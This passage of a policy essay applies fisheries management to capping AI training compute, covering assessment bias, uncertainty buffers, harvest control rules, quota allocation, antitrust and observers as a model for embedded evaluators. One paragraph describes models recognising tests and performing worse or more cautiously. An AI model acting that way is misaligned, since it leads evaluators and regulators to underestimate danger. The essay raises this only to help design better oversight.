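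### How far other assessments miss

Northern cod could have been an exception. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Science, 2024), Edgar, Bates and colleagues looked for the same error worldwide. They collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks, most of them better studied and managed than the average fishery. Nobody knows the true number of fish, so they compared each older assessment's estimate for its final year with the latest assessment's estimate for the same year. The latest assessment uses data collected since then. For example, fish too young to appear in the catches of 2010 are caught a few years later, and scientists can then infer how many there were in 2010.

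On average the older assessments were 11.5% too high, measured relative to each stock's historical maximum. They were too high for 152 of the 230 stocks. Of the old estimates, 17% were more than 1.5 times the later figure, and 8.5% were more than double it.

The stocks in the worst condition had the largest errors. With 14 years of hindsight, the estimate for a stock at a tenth of its maximum had halved, while the estimate for a stock at its maximum had risen by 23%. For overfished stocks, the error was also largest in the final year of the series, the year managers act on. A flat stock therefore appeared to have just started growing, which Edgar and colleagues call a phantom recovery. *Fisheries Research Overestimates Fish Stocks* (2024), from the German ocean research centre GEOMAR, gives the example of North Sea sole, which appeared to recover in 2018 and again in 2021. Neither recovery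 was real, and the advice based on them kept catches high.

Current assessments show that 13 of the 230 stocks have collapsed to below a tenth of their maximum, but if the bias persists, the actual number is 24.

Fisheries scientists are divided over the result. Froese and Pauly (2024) support it in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same journal, and argue that current models overestimate how productive stocks are. Two critics responded in an article carried by the fishing news site Saving Seafood (2024). Steven Cadrin, who has worked on assessments for decades, called the findings "invalid", partly because the latest assessment may be as wrong as the earlier ones. Ray Hilborn said that many managers already correct for this kind of bias, and that the bigger problem is that nobody assesses roughly half of the world's stocks.

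Cadrin's objection matters most for the contrast between healthy and overfished stocks. If the latest assessment of a stock is too low by chance, the stock is more likely to count as overfished and its earlier estimates will look too high, even if they were right. Edgar and colleagues also sorted the stocks by their condition five years earlier and found little change, although an error in the latest assessment could affect the estimate for that year too. The 11.5% average covers all stocks, so it doesn't depend on how they are sorted.

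The size of the revisions is harder to dispute than their direction. From one assessment to the next, the estimate for the same stock in the same year changed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) found similar disagreement between assessments off the American west coast. For 17 species, the error estimated within each assessment averaged 18%, but successive assessments of the same stock varied by 37%. Estimates of the 1985 spawning stock of Pacific whiting, among the best-studied fish on that coast, ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes across 15 assessments.

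The calculated error is too small because it leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. When scientists know little about a species, they fix more of the model's inputs by assumption, which makes the calculated error smaller. Of the 17 species, shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had one of the smallest calculated errors, at 9%, but the most disagreement between assessments.

### A buffer that grows with uncertainty

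One remedy is to set the limit below the best estimate, by a margin that depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Since 2006 American law has required regional councils to set yearly catch limits, and official guidelines tell them to allow for scientific uncertainty. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which covers the west coast, uses the formula

limit = best estimate × exp(σ·z)

The best estimate is the largest catch that scientists think the stock can safely support. Its uncertainty, σ, is a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of double the true value and an estimate of half of it count as equally large errors. The council chooses how high a chance it will accept that the limit exceeds the true safe catch, and z is the point on the standard normal curve with that probability below it. If the council accepts a 50% chance, z is zero and the limit equals the best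 estimate. At 40%, z is −0.253, and at 1% it is −2.326.

| Accepted chance of overshooting | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The table shows the limit as a fraction of the best estimate. With a best estimate of 100,000 tonnes and σ of 0.5, a council that accepts a 40% chance of overshooting sets the limit at about 88,000 tonnes. If it knows much less about the stock and σ is 2, the limit is about 60,000 tonnes. Poor data doesn't lower the fleet's limit when there is no buffer, but when there is one, a better assessment can raise the limit and allow a larger catch.

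Ralston and colleagues derived σ from the disagreement between past assessments, not from each assessment's own error. They got 0.36, which they considered a minimum. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) raised the figure to 0.5 for well-studied stocks, after an analysis that included errors in forecasting the next year's catch. As a rule of thumb, the committee doubled that value for stocks with less data and doubled it again for those with the least.

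The committee also made σ grow by 7.5% of its starting value for each year that an assessment ages. For a well-studied stock at an accepted chance of 40%, the buffer widens from 11.9% in the first year to 19.1% in the tenth. Only a full or updated assessment reverses this growth, so adding new catch figures to the old model isn't enough. The council's scientists still listed this penalty as part of its system in 2023, and Pacific Fishery Management Council (2023) discusses how ecosystem information might adjust it. The model leaves out some dangers, so the neighbouring North Pacific council keeps "risk tables" of climate and ecosystem concerns that may justify a further cut (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2024).

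A 40% chance of overshooting can be tolerable in a fishery because the stock can usually recover from one year's excess catch. The spread of a dangerous AI model may be irreversible, so an AI regulator would have to accept a much lower chance and set a much larger buffer. Suppose evaluators estimate that training becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ operations, with σ of 1. A regulator who accepts a 1% chance of overshooting would set the cap at about 10²⁶ operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would give up about 17 months of growth.

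The figures for a 1% chance are also less reliable than those for 40%, because they depend on the far tail of the curve. There are few past errors to check that part against, and real errors often have fatter tails than the normal curve. Setting the limit also requires a judgement about the period the risk should cover. The ceiling that Lifland and colleagues suggest, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, adds up to about 11% over a year. Their figure is for catastrophe itself, whereas the formula gives the chance of exceeding a safe limit, which may not lead to catastrophe.

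### Rules agreed in advance

The other remedy is a harvest control rule, which sets the TAC in advance for every possible assessment result. A buffer alone doesn't determine how the TAC should change when the estimate does. Without a rule, each bad assessment starts a negotiation when fishers have the most to lose, as with northern cod in 1991.

Suppose assessors always overestimate the textbook stock from earlier (K = 800,000 tonnes, r = 0.5) by 40%. When the real stock is about 286,000 tonnes, they report 400,000, so ministers set a TAC of 100,000 tonnes and keep it there. The stock adds only about 92,000 tonnes in the first year and less each year after that. In the twelfth year there are not enough fish left to fill the TAC.

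Now suppose the ministers had agreed on a rule. The fleet takes a quarter of the estimated stock when the estimate is 400,000 tonnes or more, and below that the fraction falls in a straight line to zero at 160,000 tonnes. The first year's catch is the same 100,000 tonnes. But as the stock declines, so does the estimate, and the rule cuts the catch. The stock settles at 275,000 tonnes with a catch of about 90,000 tonnes a year, even though nobody ever discovers that the assessment is wrong.

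Fisheries scientists test rules in much this way before adopting them, using a method called management strategy evaluation. They build a simulated fishery in which they know the true number of fish, generate the flawed data that a real assessor would receive, let the rule set the catch, and repeat this for decades of simulated time. They then change the simulation so that the rule's assumptions are false, for example by making fish grow more slowly than expected or having skippers under-report their catch. A good rule performs tolerably in most of these cases, even if another does better when every assumption holds. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015) published simulations of this kind for its catch limits.

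The International Whaling Commission's procedure combines the two remedies. According to Ralston and colleagues, it calculates a range of catch limits consistent with the data and chooses one near the 40th percentile. More recently, the commission for tuna in the western and central Pacific adopted an interim management procedure. ISSF, a tuna conservation foundation, welcomed the procedure in *Delivering on Science While Delaying on Monitoring for Pacific Tuna Fisheries* but complained that the same meeting had put off decisions on monitoring, which provides data that such a procedure relies on.

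The example above works only because the estimate fell when the stock did. If assessors had relied on a hyperstable catch rate, the estimate would have stayed near 400,000 tonnes while the patches of fish lasted, and the rule would have kept allowing a catch of 100,000 tonnes.

### How uncertain capability measurements are

AI evaluators face a disagreement between indices much like the one in 1986. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it reported that people could solve all of the test's environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

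Both results are correct. A standard setup is fairer for comparing developers, but an adapted one comes closer to showing how much someone can get out of a model. A cap should be based on how much someone can get out, so the regulator should use the higher score. Averaging the two scores to get 85% would repeat what the cod assessors did in 1986.

Even the higher score is only a lower bound on capability. A model that answers every question correctly could be slightly or far too strong for the test, and its score would be the same. In the S-shaped formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, no finite capability corresponds to a score of exactly 100%. Evaluators need to have harder tests ready before such a model arrives if they are to measure its capability.

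The gap between setups also suggests how to estimate σ for AI. If evaluators run one test many times on one setup, the scores may agree closely, but their spread reflects only the kind of error calculated within a single stock assessment. To find the larger error, several teams would have to test the same model independently, each with its own methods, and estimate σ from the spread of their conclusions. Ralston and colleagues needed assessments from about two decades to do this for fish, but AI evaluators could do it within weeks, though they would duplicate some work.

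Models may also recognize when they are being tested, a source of error with no close counterpart in a stock assessment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, found that the model showed more signs of doing so. If a model performs worse or behaves more cautiously on tests it recognizes, evaluators will underestimate the danger. A buffer allows for errors in either direction, but this one would go mostly in the unsafe direction, and repeating the same tests would not reduce it.

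Edgar and colleagues recommend that assessors of overfished stocks check how far off earlier estimates were and assume that the error continues. Evaluators could do the same with AI. Whenever they find a better way to bring out a model's abilities, they could retest older models and record how far the original scores fell short. They would then add any typical shortfall to the next model's score before applying any buffer. Edgar and colleagues also propose an independent "red team" for each assessment to develop the pessimistic scenarios. For AI, such a team would try to show that a model is more capable than its developer reports.

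### What would trigger a tighter AI cap

Lifland and colleagues would adjust compute minimums by measured capability, which is already the outline of a control rule. Their example leaves a company 5% of its compute for unpublished work on stronger models. To enforce a temporary pause, they suggest that companies could be required to spend all their compute on running models for outside customers. A rule agreed in advance could connect these two settings. For example, the 5% might fall to 2% if the capability index rose by more than a set amount in three months, and to zero if a model passed a test of doing AI research without human help. These numbers are illustrative, and developers and the regulator would have to agree on real ones before anyone knew whose model would reach the trigger first.

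A trigger based only on the rate of change would be risky, because errors in it accumulate. Suppose algorithms become 10× as efficient each year, but the tests detect only 80% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A regulator who cuts the compute cap to match the measured gain divides it by 6.3 instead of 10. Effective compute then rises by a factor of about 1.6 in the first year and 2.5 over two years, while every report shows it holding steady. In the fishery example, the same kind of persistent error did limited harm because a smaller stock grows faster for its size, which eventually balanced the excess catch, but AI development has no similar mechanism to offset the error. The rule therefore also needs a trigger based on the level of capability, measured with new tests that evaluators don't calibrate to last year's results.

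The cod record suggests that the rule should require more evidence to loosen a limit than to tighten it. One anomalous survey in 1986 outweighed several years of decline. An AI cap could tighten after a single worrying result but loosen only after two or three reassuring rounds of tests by different teams. This would sometimes hold developers back for no reason. But if a false alarm delays them by three months and the consequences of a missed warning can't be undone, the rule should allow for a fair number of false alarms.

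Missing data should also count as a trigger. If a developer refuses access, or a test saturates and no harder one is ready, σ should rise automatically, as it does for an ageing stock assessment. Otherwise a developer that expects a bad result gains by delaying the test.

The yearly fisheries cycle is far too slow for setting limits on AI. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, so a regulator who tested models every March would have missed the whole rise. Fisheries managers sometimes adjust limits during a season, but AI regulators would have to do so routinely.

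An AI assessment goes out of date much faster than a fish stock assessment. Ho's 80% range for algorithmic progress, 2× to 50× a year, gives a σ of about 1.26 for a forecast one year ahead. By the west coast council's figures, σ for a well-studied fish stock grows by less than 0.04 a year. Uncertainty about AI efficiency grows more than 30 times as fast, and within five months it exceeds the σ of 0.5 that the council assigns to a new stock assessment.

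Slow measurement also makes the cap more restrictive for developers. Suppose a regulator sets a compute threshold in January that must still hold in December, and accepts a 1% chance that algorithmic progress will make it too high by then. Ho's best guess of 10× requires dividing the threshold by 10, and the buffer for the 1% risk then multiplies it by exp(−2.326 × 1.26), or about 0.05. Developers therefore start the year with roughly 1/190 of the previous threshold.

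If evaluators could measure efficiency accurately every quarter, each forecast would cover only three months, and σ would be about 0.31. The regulator could accept a 0.25% chance of overshooting each quarter, which keeps the yearly total near 1%. If progress matched the best guess, the threshold in the last quarter would be about 1/24 of the original. Developers would have nearly eight times as much compute for the same risk. Real measurements would be less accurate and the gain smaller, but even companies that dislike a cap would have a strong interest in frequent testing.

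Testing on fixed dates is not enough either, because a company may finish a new model the day after an evaluation. The rule should also require tests at set points during training and before a model starts helping to build its successor. The regulator should first simulate the rule with efficiency growing at any rate in Ho's range, tests that read too low, and developers that delay their reports. These simulations would be cruder than those for fish, which draw on decades of data about growth and breeding, but they could still reveal rules that fail under conditions nobody can rule out.

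Walters and Maguire doubted that fisheries could always afford assessments accurate enough to set safe catches. They suggested closing large areas to fishing, which limits the share of the stock that boats can reach even if the estimate of the stock's size is wrong. A waiting period between generations of AI models gives similar protection. A 90-day wait is the same length whether a model scores 70.3% or 100%, so it should apply from the start, and the capability triggers should decide only when to lengthen it.

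## Dividing the cap among rivals

In a fishery with a total allowable catch but no individual quotas, the limit applies to the whole fleet, and no skipper has a limit of their own. Officials close the season once landings reach the total, and each boat keeps whatever it caught before then. Economists call the resulting competition among boats the race to fish.

By the early 1990s the halibut fleet off Alaska could take most of the year's catch in two or three openings of about 24 hours each. Crews fished through the night and in dangerous weather because missing one opening could cost them half their halibut income for the year. They abandoned lines they had no time to haul, and the hooks went on killing fish. Most of the halibut reached port within the same few days, so processors froze it and paid less. In 1995 the US government gave each vessel owner a percentage of the annual catch limit,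 and the season lengthened to about eight months.

The race also leads owners to waste money on boats. Suppose 100 boats share a limit of 33,000 tonnes and each catches 11 tonnes a day. The season lasts 30 days and each boat lands 330 tonnes. If one owner buys a bigger engine and doubles the boat's daily catch, that boat lands about 653 tonnes and the season ends a few hours early. If every owner does the same, the season lasts 15 days, each boat lands 330 tonnes again, and all 100 owners have paid for a bigger engine. *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, describes this overinvestment in vessels as one of the race's main costs.

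An AI cap could start a similar race. Suppose every developer may use 5% of its compute for unpublished work on stronger models, and this allowance falls to 2% once a frontier-wide capability index rises too fast. The developer that caused the rise keeps its stronger model, while every developer's allowance is cut. Each developer therefore has a reason to train as much as it can before the cut. Separate allowances, with triggers based on each developer's own models, would remove that reason.

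Guaranteed allowances would not end the race among developers, however. A developer with one can still lose customers to a rival that releases a better model a month earlier, whereas a skipper with a guaranteed 330 tonnes loses little if a neighbour fishes first.

### Evidence that individual shares work

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 11,135 commercial fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had individual transferable quotas, which are shares of the total catch that the holders can sell. The study counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than a tenth of its highest catch up to then. By this definition, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the rate among the 121 with quotas was about half the rate among the rest.

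Governments may have introduced individual quotas mainly in fisheries that were already healthier, and many of the 121 quota fisheries are in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and colleagues therefore compared the quota fisheries with others from the same region or for related species. The gap shrank from about 14 percentage points in the simplest analysis to about 7.

Some of those 7 points could still come from selection, so the trend over time is better evidence. Among fisheries without individual quotas, the share that had collapsed rose by about half a percentage point a year. Each year under individual quotas offset roughly that much, so the share stopped rising among fisheries that had them.

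*Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) studied 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares, which are individual or group rights to part of the total catch. It matched each one with a similar fishery that had not adopted them, and compared how the catch was spread over the year before and after the change. On average, catch shares lengthened the season.

NOAA Sea Grant's *Research highlight* (2017) mentions some counterexamples in fisheries with several species. Kaczan explained that crews may hurry to catch a minor species to leave more time for a valuable one. AI developers might do something similar if a cap covered only one stage of development. A company with a fixed allowance for pre-training, for example, could put more effort into the later stages.

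The two studies measure different things, since a longer season does not prove there are more fish. A fishery that adopts individual shares also tends to get a firm total limit and closer monitoring at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The evidence is fairly strong that shares slow the race to fish, but weaker that they protect the stock by themselves.

### Consolidation and windfalls

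When holders can sell their shares, quota tends to end up with fewer owners. The number of boats fishing for halibut off Alaska fell by well over half after 1995. The reform was meant to cause some of this decline, because the race for fish had produced far more boats than the catch required. But crews lost jobs, and some small ports lost their fleets. Alaska's rules limit how much quota one person may hold, which slows this concentration.

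The first holders also receive a windfall. Governments have usually given out shares free, in proportion to past catches, so anyone who starts fishing later has to buy or rent them. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against two fishermen in this way. The committee accepted Iceland's use of catches from the early 1980s to set quotas as a temporary measure, but objected to making the privilege permanent.

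Free allowances for AI would go to a handful of companies that are already among the most valuable in the world. New entrants might have to buy allowances from the rivals they hoped to challenge. Allowances that expire after a year or two, with no right of renewal, would reduce the windfall. Fisheries economists often prefer permanent shares because their owners profit when the stock recovers. That argument is weaker for AI, which has no stock that regrows.

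### North-east Atlantic mackerel

States that share a fish stock can divide the catch only by agreement, because nobody can impose shares on them as a national government can on its own fleet. Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic migrate through the waters of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russian boats catch them in international waters. All these parties receive the same advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), but they have never agreed on a full division of the catch, so each has usually set its own quota.

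ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) reports that the resulting catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010. Catches peaked in 2014 at 1.4 million tonnes, against an advised maximum of about 1.01 million. The figures after 2014 are in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Advised maximum | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
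| 2015 | 906 | 1,229 | 1,216 | 34% |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (expected) | 31% |
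| 2026 | 174 | see below | about 400 (expected) | about 129% |

From 2019 to 2024, the total catch each year stayed below the sum of the quotas that governments had declared for their own fleets. Better inspection would have achieved little, because the quotas themselves added up to too much.

The advice for 2026 was 70% lower than for 2025 because the spawning stock had fallen below its critical limit, under which it may no longer produce enough young fish. In December 2025 four of the parties made a deal without the EU or Greenland. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a total allowable catch of 299,010 tonnes, which is 71% above the advice. It gives 30.55% of that total to the UK, 26.40% to Norway, 12.00% to the Faroe Islands and 10.50% to Iceland. The arrangement runs through 2028.

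These shares add up to 79.45%. Russia then claimed 22.5%, or 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The five parties together claimed about 102% of a total that was already too high, not counting any share for the EU or Greenland.

The EU at first followed the scientific advice when it set a provisional quota for the first half of 2026 (European Commission, 2025). A few months later it based its quota on the 299,010 tonnes instead. A senior Commission official said the purpose was "to ensure a level playing field", according to the trade news site FiskerForum. The EU's restraint had not persuaded the others to cut their quotas, and it had put the EU's own boats at a disadvantage.

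The governments dispute the science a little. WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports that most members of the regional fisheries commission had already rejected a limit in line with the advice. But 299,010 tonnes is one of the alternatives ICES itself listed, calculated with a standard formula that reduces fishing in proportion to the size of the stock. ICES put the chance that the stock would still be below its critical limit in 2027 at 57% with that catch, 50% with the advised catch and 39% with no fishing. The four parties accepted the estimate of the stock and chose a less cautious rule. In June 2026 they and Greenland jointly asked ICES to compare rules for rebuilding the stock (ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026)).

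ICES had forecast about 2.7 million tonnes of spawning mackerel for 2026, but the new estimate is 3.2 million, just above the critical limit. The advised catch for 2027 doubled to 352,938 tonnes. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, attributes the improvement to a reasonable number of young fish and to fleets roughly halving their catch since 2025. It still estimates a 33% risk that the stock will fall below the limit in 2028, even if everyone follows the advice.

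In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, Strong (2026) reports that Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish mackerel industry group, said the recovery vindicated the 2026 limit. This gives the decision too much credit, because the governments could not have known how many young fish would appear. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) quotes the conservation group Blue Marine Foundation as saying the stock has fallen by 72% since 2016. Gatt agrees with the critics that all the coastal states need a sharing deal.

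Like mackerel, Atlantic yellowfin tuna has an agreed total catch but no agreed allocation, and fleets have exceeded the total for 12 years (Bylett 2026, *Still no agreement for yellowfin tuna allocation*). Governments again failed to agree on shares in November.

The same could happen with an international AI cap. The United States and China might agree on how much frontier training is safe in a year, and each might then claim 60% of it. Inspectors could confirm that both countries kept to their national limits, and the total could still be 20% over the cap. An agreement on a total therefore needs to specify national shares, or at least a default division that applies until the parties negotiate a better one.

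The four-party mackerel deal is a more encouraging precedent in one respect, because the parties traded shares. Before any trades, the UK's share was 25.36%. Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then gave up a combined 5.19 percentage points in bilateral arrangements, and the UK gained the same amount. Fishing nations often exchange quota for access to each other's waters. Governments negotiating over AI could also trade, for instance by offering access to chips or markets to a country that accepts a smaller share.

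### How past use rewards a build-up

Past catch is the most common basis for dividing a quota, because there are records of it and using it lets existing businesses carry on. But fishers who expect this can gain a larger share by catching more now.

Iceland's mackerel catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005, less than 0.1% of the total, to 36,706 tonnes in 2007, 112,286 in 2008 and 159,263 in 2011, about 17% of the total. The Faroe Islands' catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Both countries were part of the 2025 deal, which gave Iceland a share more than a hundred times its share of the 2005 catch. Europêche, which represents the EU fishing industry, complained that the deal rewarded countries for setting inflated quotas.

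But mackerel also spread north and west during those years, and Iceland could reasonably argue that a country is entitled to catch fish that feed in its waters. Scottish fishers and processors want a long-term division based largely on this principle, called zonal attachment, according to The Skipper's *Scottish Mackerel Fishermen & Processors Slam Catch Advice For 2026*. Building up a catch also doesn't guarantee a share. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014, but the 2025 deal left Greenland out.

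AI compute has no equivalent of zonal attachment, so negotiators would be more tempted to rely on past use. Suppose five developers have equal compute, and a regulator announces that next year's shares will depend on how much each has by then. If one developer doubles its compute, its share rises from 20% to 33%, and each of the others falls to just under 17%. If all five double, each still has 20%, but the industry has twice as many chips. Announcing the cap would thus speed up the build-up it was meant to control. The extra chips would remain afterwards, and because they were expensive, their owners would have a reason to lobby for a looser limit.

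Even without strategic buying, the baseline date greatly affects each developer's share because compute grows so fast. Two developers might start with equal compute, then one grows fivefold in a year while the other doubles. A baseline set at the start would give each 50% of the cap, but a baseline set a year later would give the faster-growing developer 71%.

American fisheries councils deal with this by publishing a control date early in their deliberations and warning that catches after it may not count towards anyone's share. A regulator of AI could choose a date that has already passed, such as 30 June 2026, four weeks before the open letter from AI employees. Auditors could reconstruct each company's compute on that date from chip deliveries, cloud contracts and electricity bills. Companies with large orders awaiting delivery would object, some with good reason, but they could not change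 how much compute they had on that date.

### Ways to divide an AI cap

The main ways of dividing the cap have different effects on who builds what. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have 600, 300 and 100 units of compute, and evaluators consider 50 units a safe total for unpublished work on stronger models.

| Rule | Allowance for A, B and C | If A doubles its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of each company's current compute | 30, 15, 5 | 60, 15, 5 |
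| Fixed total, divided by compute on a past date | 30, 15, 5 | No change |
| Same absolute ceiling for each company | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | No change |
| Auction of 50 units | Depends on the bids | A may be able to bid more |

Equal percentages are the easiest to agree on, since nobody has to negotiate an individual share and every company can say it is making the same sacrifice. The compute minimums that Lifland and colleagues propose work this way. But the rule rewards companies for building up compute at any time, not only before the baseline date. When A doubles its compute, the total rises from 50 units to 80. To get back to 50, the regulator would have to lower everyone's percentage to 3.1%, and B and C would get fewer units because A expanded.

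An absolute ceiling removes that reward. It also limits the most capable developer directly, which matters if the main danger comes from whichever model is furthest ahead. In the example, A's allowance falls by almost half, while C's more than triples. Developers that are behind might therefore speed up, and A would probably resist the rule. Each new company would add 16.7 units to the total unless the regulator lowered the ceiling. The law would also have to treat companies under common control as one.

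An auction gives the windfall to the public. It also lets new companies enter without incumbents' permission, if they can raise the money. But the richest developer might buy all the allowances, including some it wants only to keep from its rivals.

Under any of these rules, including an auction, the regulator could also let developers trade their allowances afterwards. In a fishery, trade moves quota to the boats that can use it most cheaply. Any consolidation that results is mainly a social and economic problem, because a tonne of halibut has roughly the same effect on the stock whoever catches it. In AI, consolidation would be a safety problem, because larger training runs can produce more capable models. If A bought the allowances of B and C, the total would still be 50 units, within the cap, but A's allowance would rise from 30 to 50, and it could train a more dangerous model.

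Dividing a fixed total using a past date as the baseline, and limiting how much any one developer may hold, avoids the worst of these problems. The regulator could reserve perhaps a tenth of the total to auction to newcomers. It could also allow short-term leases that keep developers under the limit, but ban permanent sales. Incumbents would still have a large advantage, but trying to remove most of it at the start might prevent a cap from being adopted at all.

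### When competitors may agree

Companies can also divide a cap among themselves, which saves officials a long fight over shares. Companies in the Pacific whiting fishery off the American west coast did this in 1997. The government had reserved part of the total catch for factory trawlers, which catch and process fish on board, and four companies operated these ships. They wanted to form a cooperative and give each member a fixed share of the reserved catch, so that they could stop racing each other for fish.

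Agreements between competitors to divide output are normally among the clearest violations of American antitrust law, so the companies first asked the Justice Department to review their plan. The department replied that it did not intend to challenge it. The government had already fixed how much whiting the ships could catch, so the agreement would not reduce the catch, and slower fishing would let the crews get more food from each tonne. The cooperative went ahead, and the race for fish ended.

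That precedent is useful for AI only once a government has set a cap. If Congress limited the industry to 50 units, developers could argue, as the whiting companies did, that dividing the 50 units would not restrict output further. No such limit exists yet, so if leading developers agreed privately to train less, the agreement itself would reduce output, which is what antitrust law exists to prevent. They could argue that the agreement made the public safer, but American courts have been reluctant to accept safety as a defence for agreements that restrict competition.

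Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The Associated Press reports that he asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News).

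Both positions are reasonable because they concern different activities. Antitrust law does not stop OpenAI from deciding on its own to admit embedded evaluators, delay a model or spend more on safety research. But OpenAI would risk violating it by agreeing with Anthropic and Google on how much each will train. A waiver for safety talks might not cover such an agreement unless its terms extended to limits on training.

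On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one. The suit could still discourage coordination, because company lawyers may advise executives to avoid even lawful discussions while it continues.

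The whiting companies' approach would reduce this risk. Congress or an agency would set the total, the developers would propose a division, and the Justice Department would review it before anyone acted on it. Officials should also attend the talks and publish the result, because rivals meeting about training allowances could also discuss prices and release dates. Smaller developers would need a chance to object, since the largest ones would divide the cap without them. Because these companies sell their models worldwide, U.S. approval would not protect them from competition authorities in the European Union or elsewhere.

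## Observers on vessels and evaluators inside AI companies

Once each developer has an allowance, the regulator needs evidence that developers are keeping to it. Fisheries authorities get some of their best evidence from observers, who sail with the crew and record what comes up in the net. Embedded evaluators would do a similar job inside AI companies. Six began work at Anthropic in October 2026.

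### An observer's trip

An observer may spend a day on a small coastal boat or months on a factory trawler. When the crew hauls in the net, the observer records the time, place and depth and estimates the total weight of the catch. Because 20 tonnes of fish is too much to sort by hand, the observer fills baskets at intervals as the catch passes, then sorts, weighs and measures the fish in them. The observer also records what the crew throws back, which port officials never see. Most observers have no power to stop a crew from fishing, and the authorities decide later how to respond to what the observers recorded.

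According to *Catch monitoring by fisheries observers in the United States and Canada*, a basic observer programme documents how much fish a fishery takes, with enough detail about time and place for scientists and managers to use. Most programmes have to rely on a sample of trips, which is sometimes tiny. In *Methods for analysing bycatches with observer data*, Lawson (2001) put coverage in the western and central Pacific at 3.90% of the tuna caught by purse seiners between 1994 and 2000. For longliners, which set long lines of baited hooks, it was 0.18% between 1987 and 2000.

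Ideally, officials choose at random which trips will carry an observer. A skipper gives notice before sailing, and a computer program selects whether an observer will come along. In the groundfish fisheries of Canada's Gulf of St Lawrence, vessels must take an observer when the programme assigns one, as a condition of the licence.

Officials then scale the sample up to the fleet. They know the total weight of fish the fleet landed, so they often multiply it by the ratio of discarded to kept fish on the observed trips. If observers see d tonnes discarded and k tonnes kept, and the fleet lands K tonnes, the estimate of total discards is K × d/k.

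### When observed trips differ from the rest

This calculation works only if the observed trips resemble the unobserved ones. Deployment bias arises when observers end up on an unrepresentative set of trips, for example because the smallest boats have no spare bunk. The observer effect arises when a crew fishes differently because someone is watching. The crew might avoid a place full of young fish, or keep fish it would normally throw back.

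Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips and catches 10 tonnes on each, with observers on 200 of them. Crews discard 5% of the catch on the observed trips and 15% on the rest. On the observed trips, they discard 100 tonnes and keep 1,900, and the whole fleet lands 8,700. Applying the observed ratio of discards to kept catch to the fleet's landings gives an estimate of about 458 tonnes of discards, or 5% of the estimated catch. The fleet actually discarded 1,300 tonnes, or 13%.

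In general, if observers cover a fraction f of the catch, and crews discard a share w when watched and u when unwatched, the estimate is too low by (1 − f)(u − w). The error is 8 percentage points in the example, and would be 5 points if observers covered half the catch and 1 point if they covered 90%.

The usual margin of error does not reveal this. If discards on the observed trips vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 200 trips give a 95% range of roughly 4.3% to 5.7%. The estimate looks precise, but the true figure is far outside that range.

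Either bias could produce these numbers, and each needs a different remedy. Random selection prevents deployment bias, but a crew selected at random can still behave well just for the observed trip.

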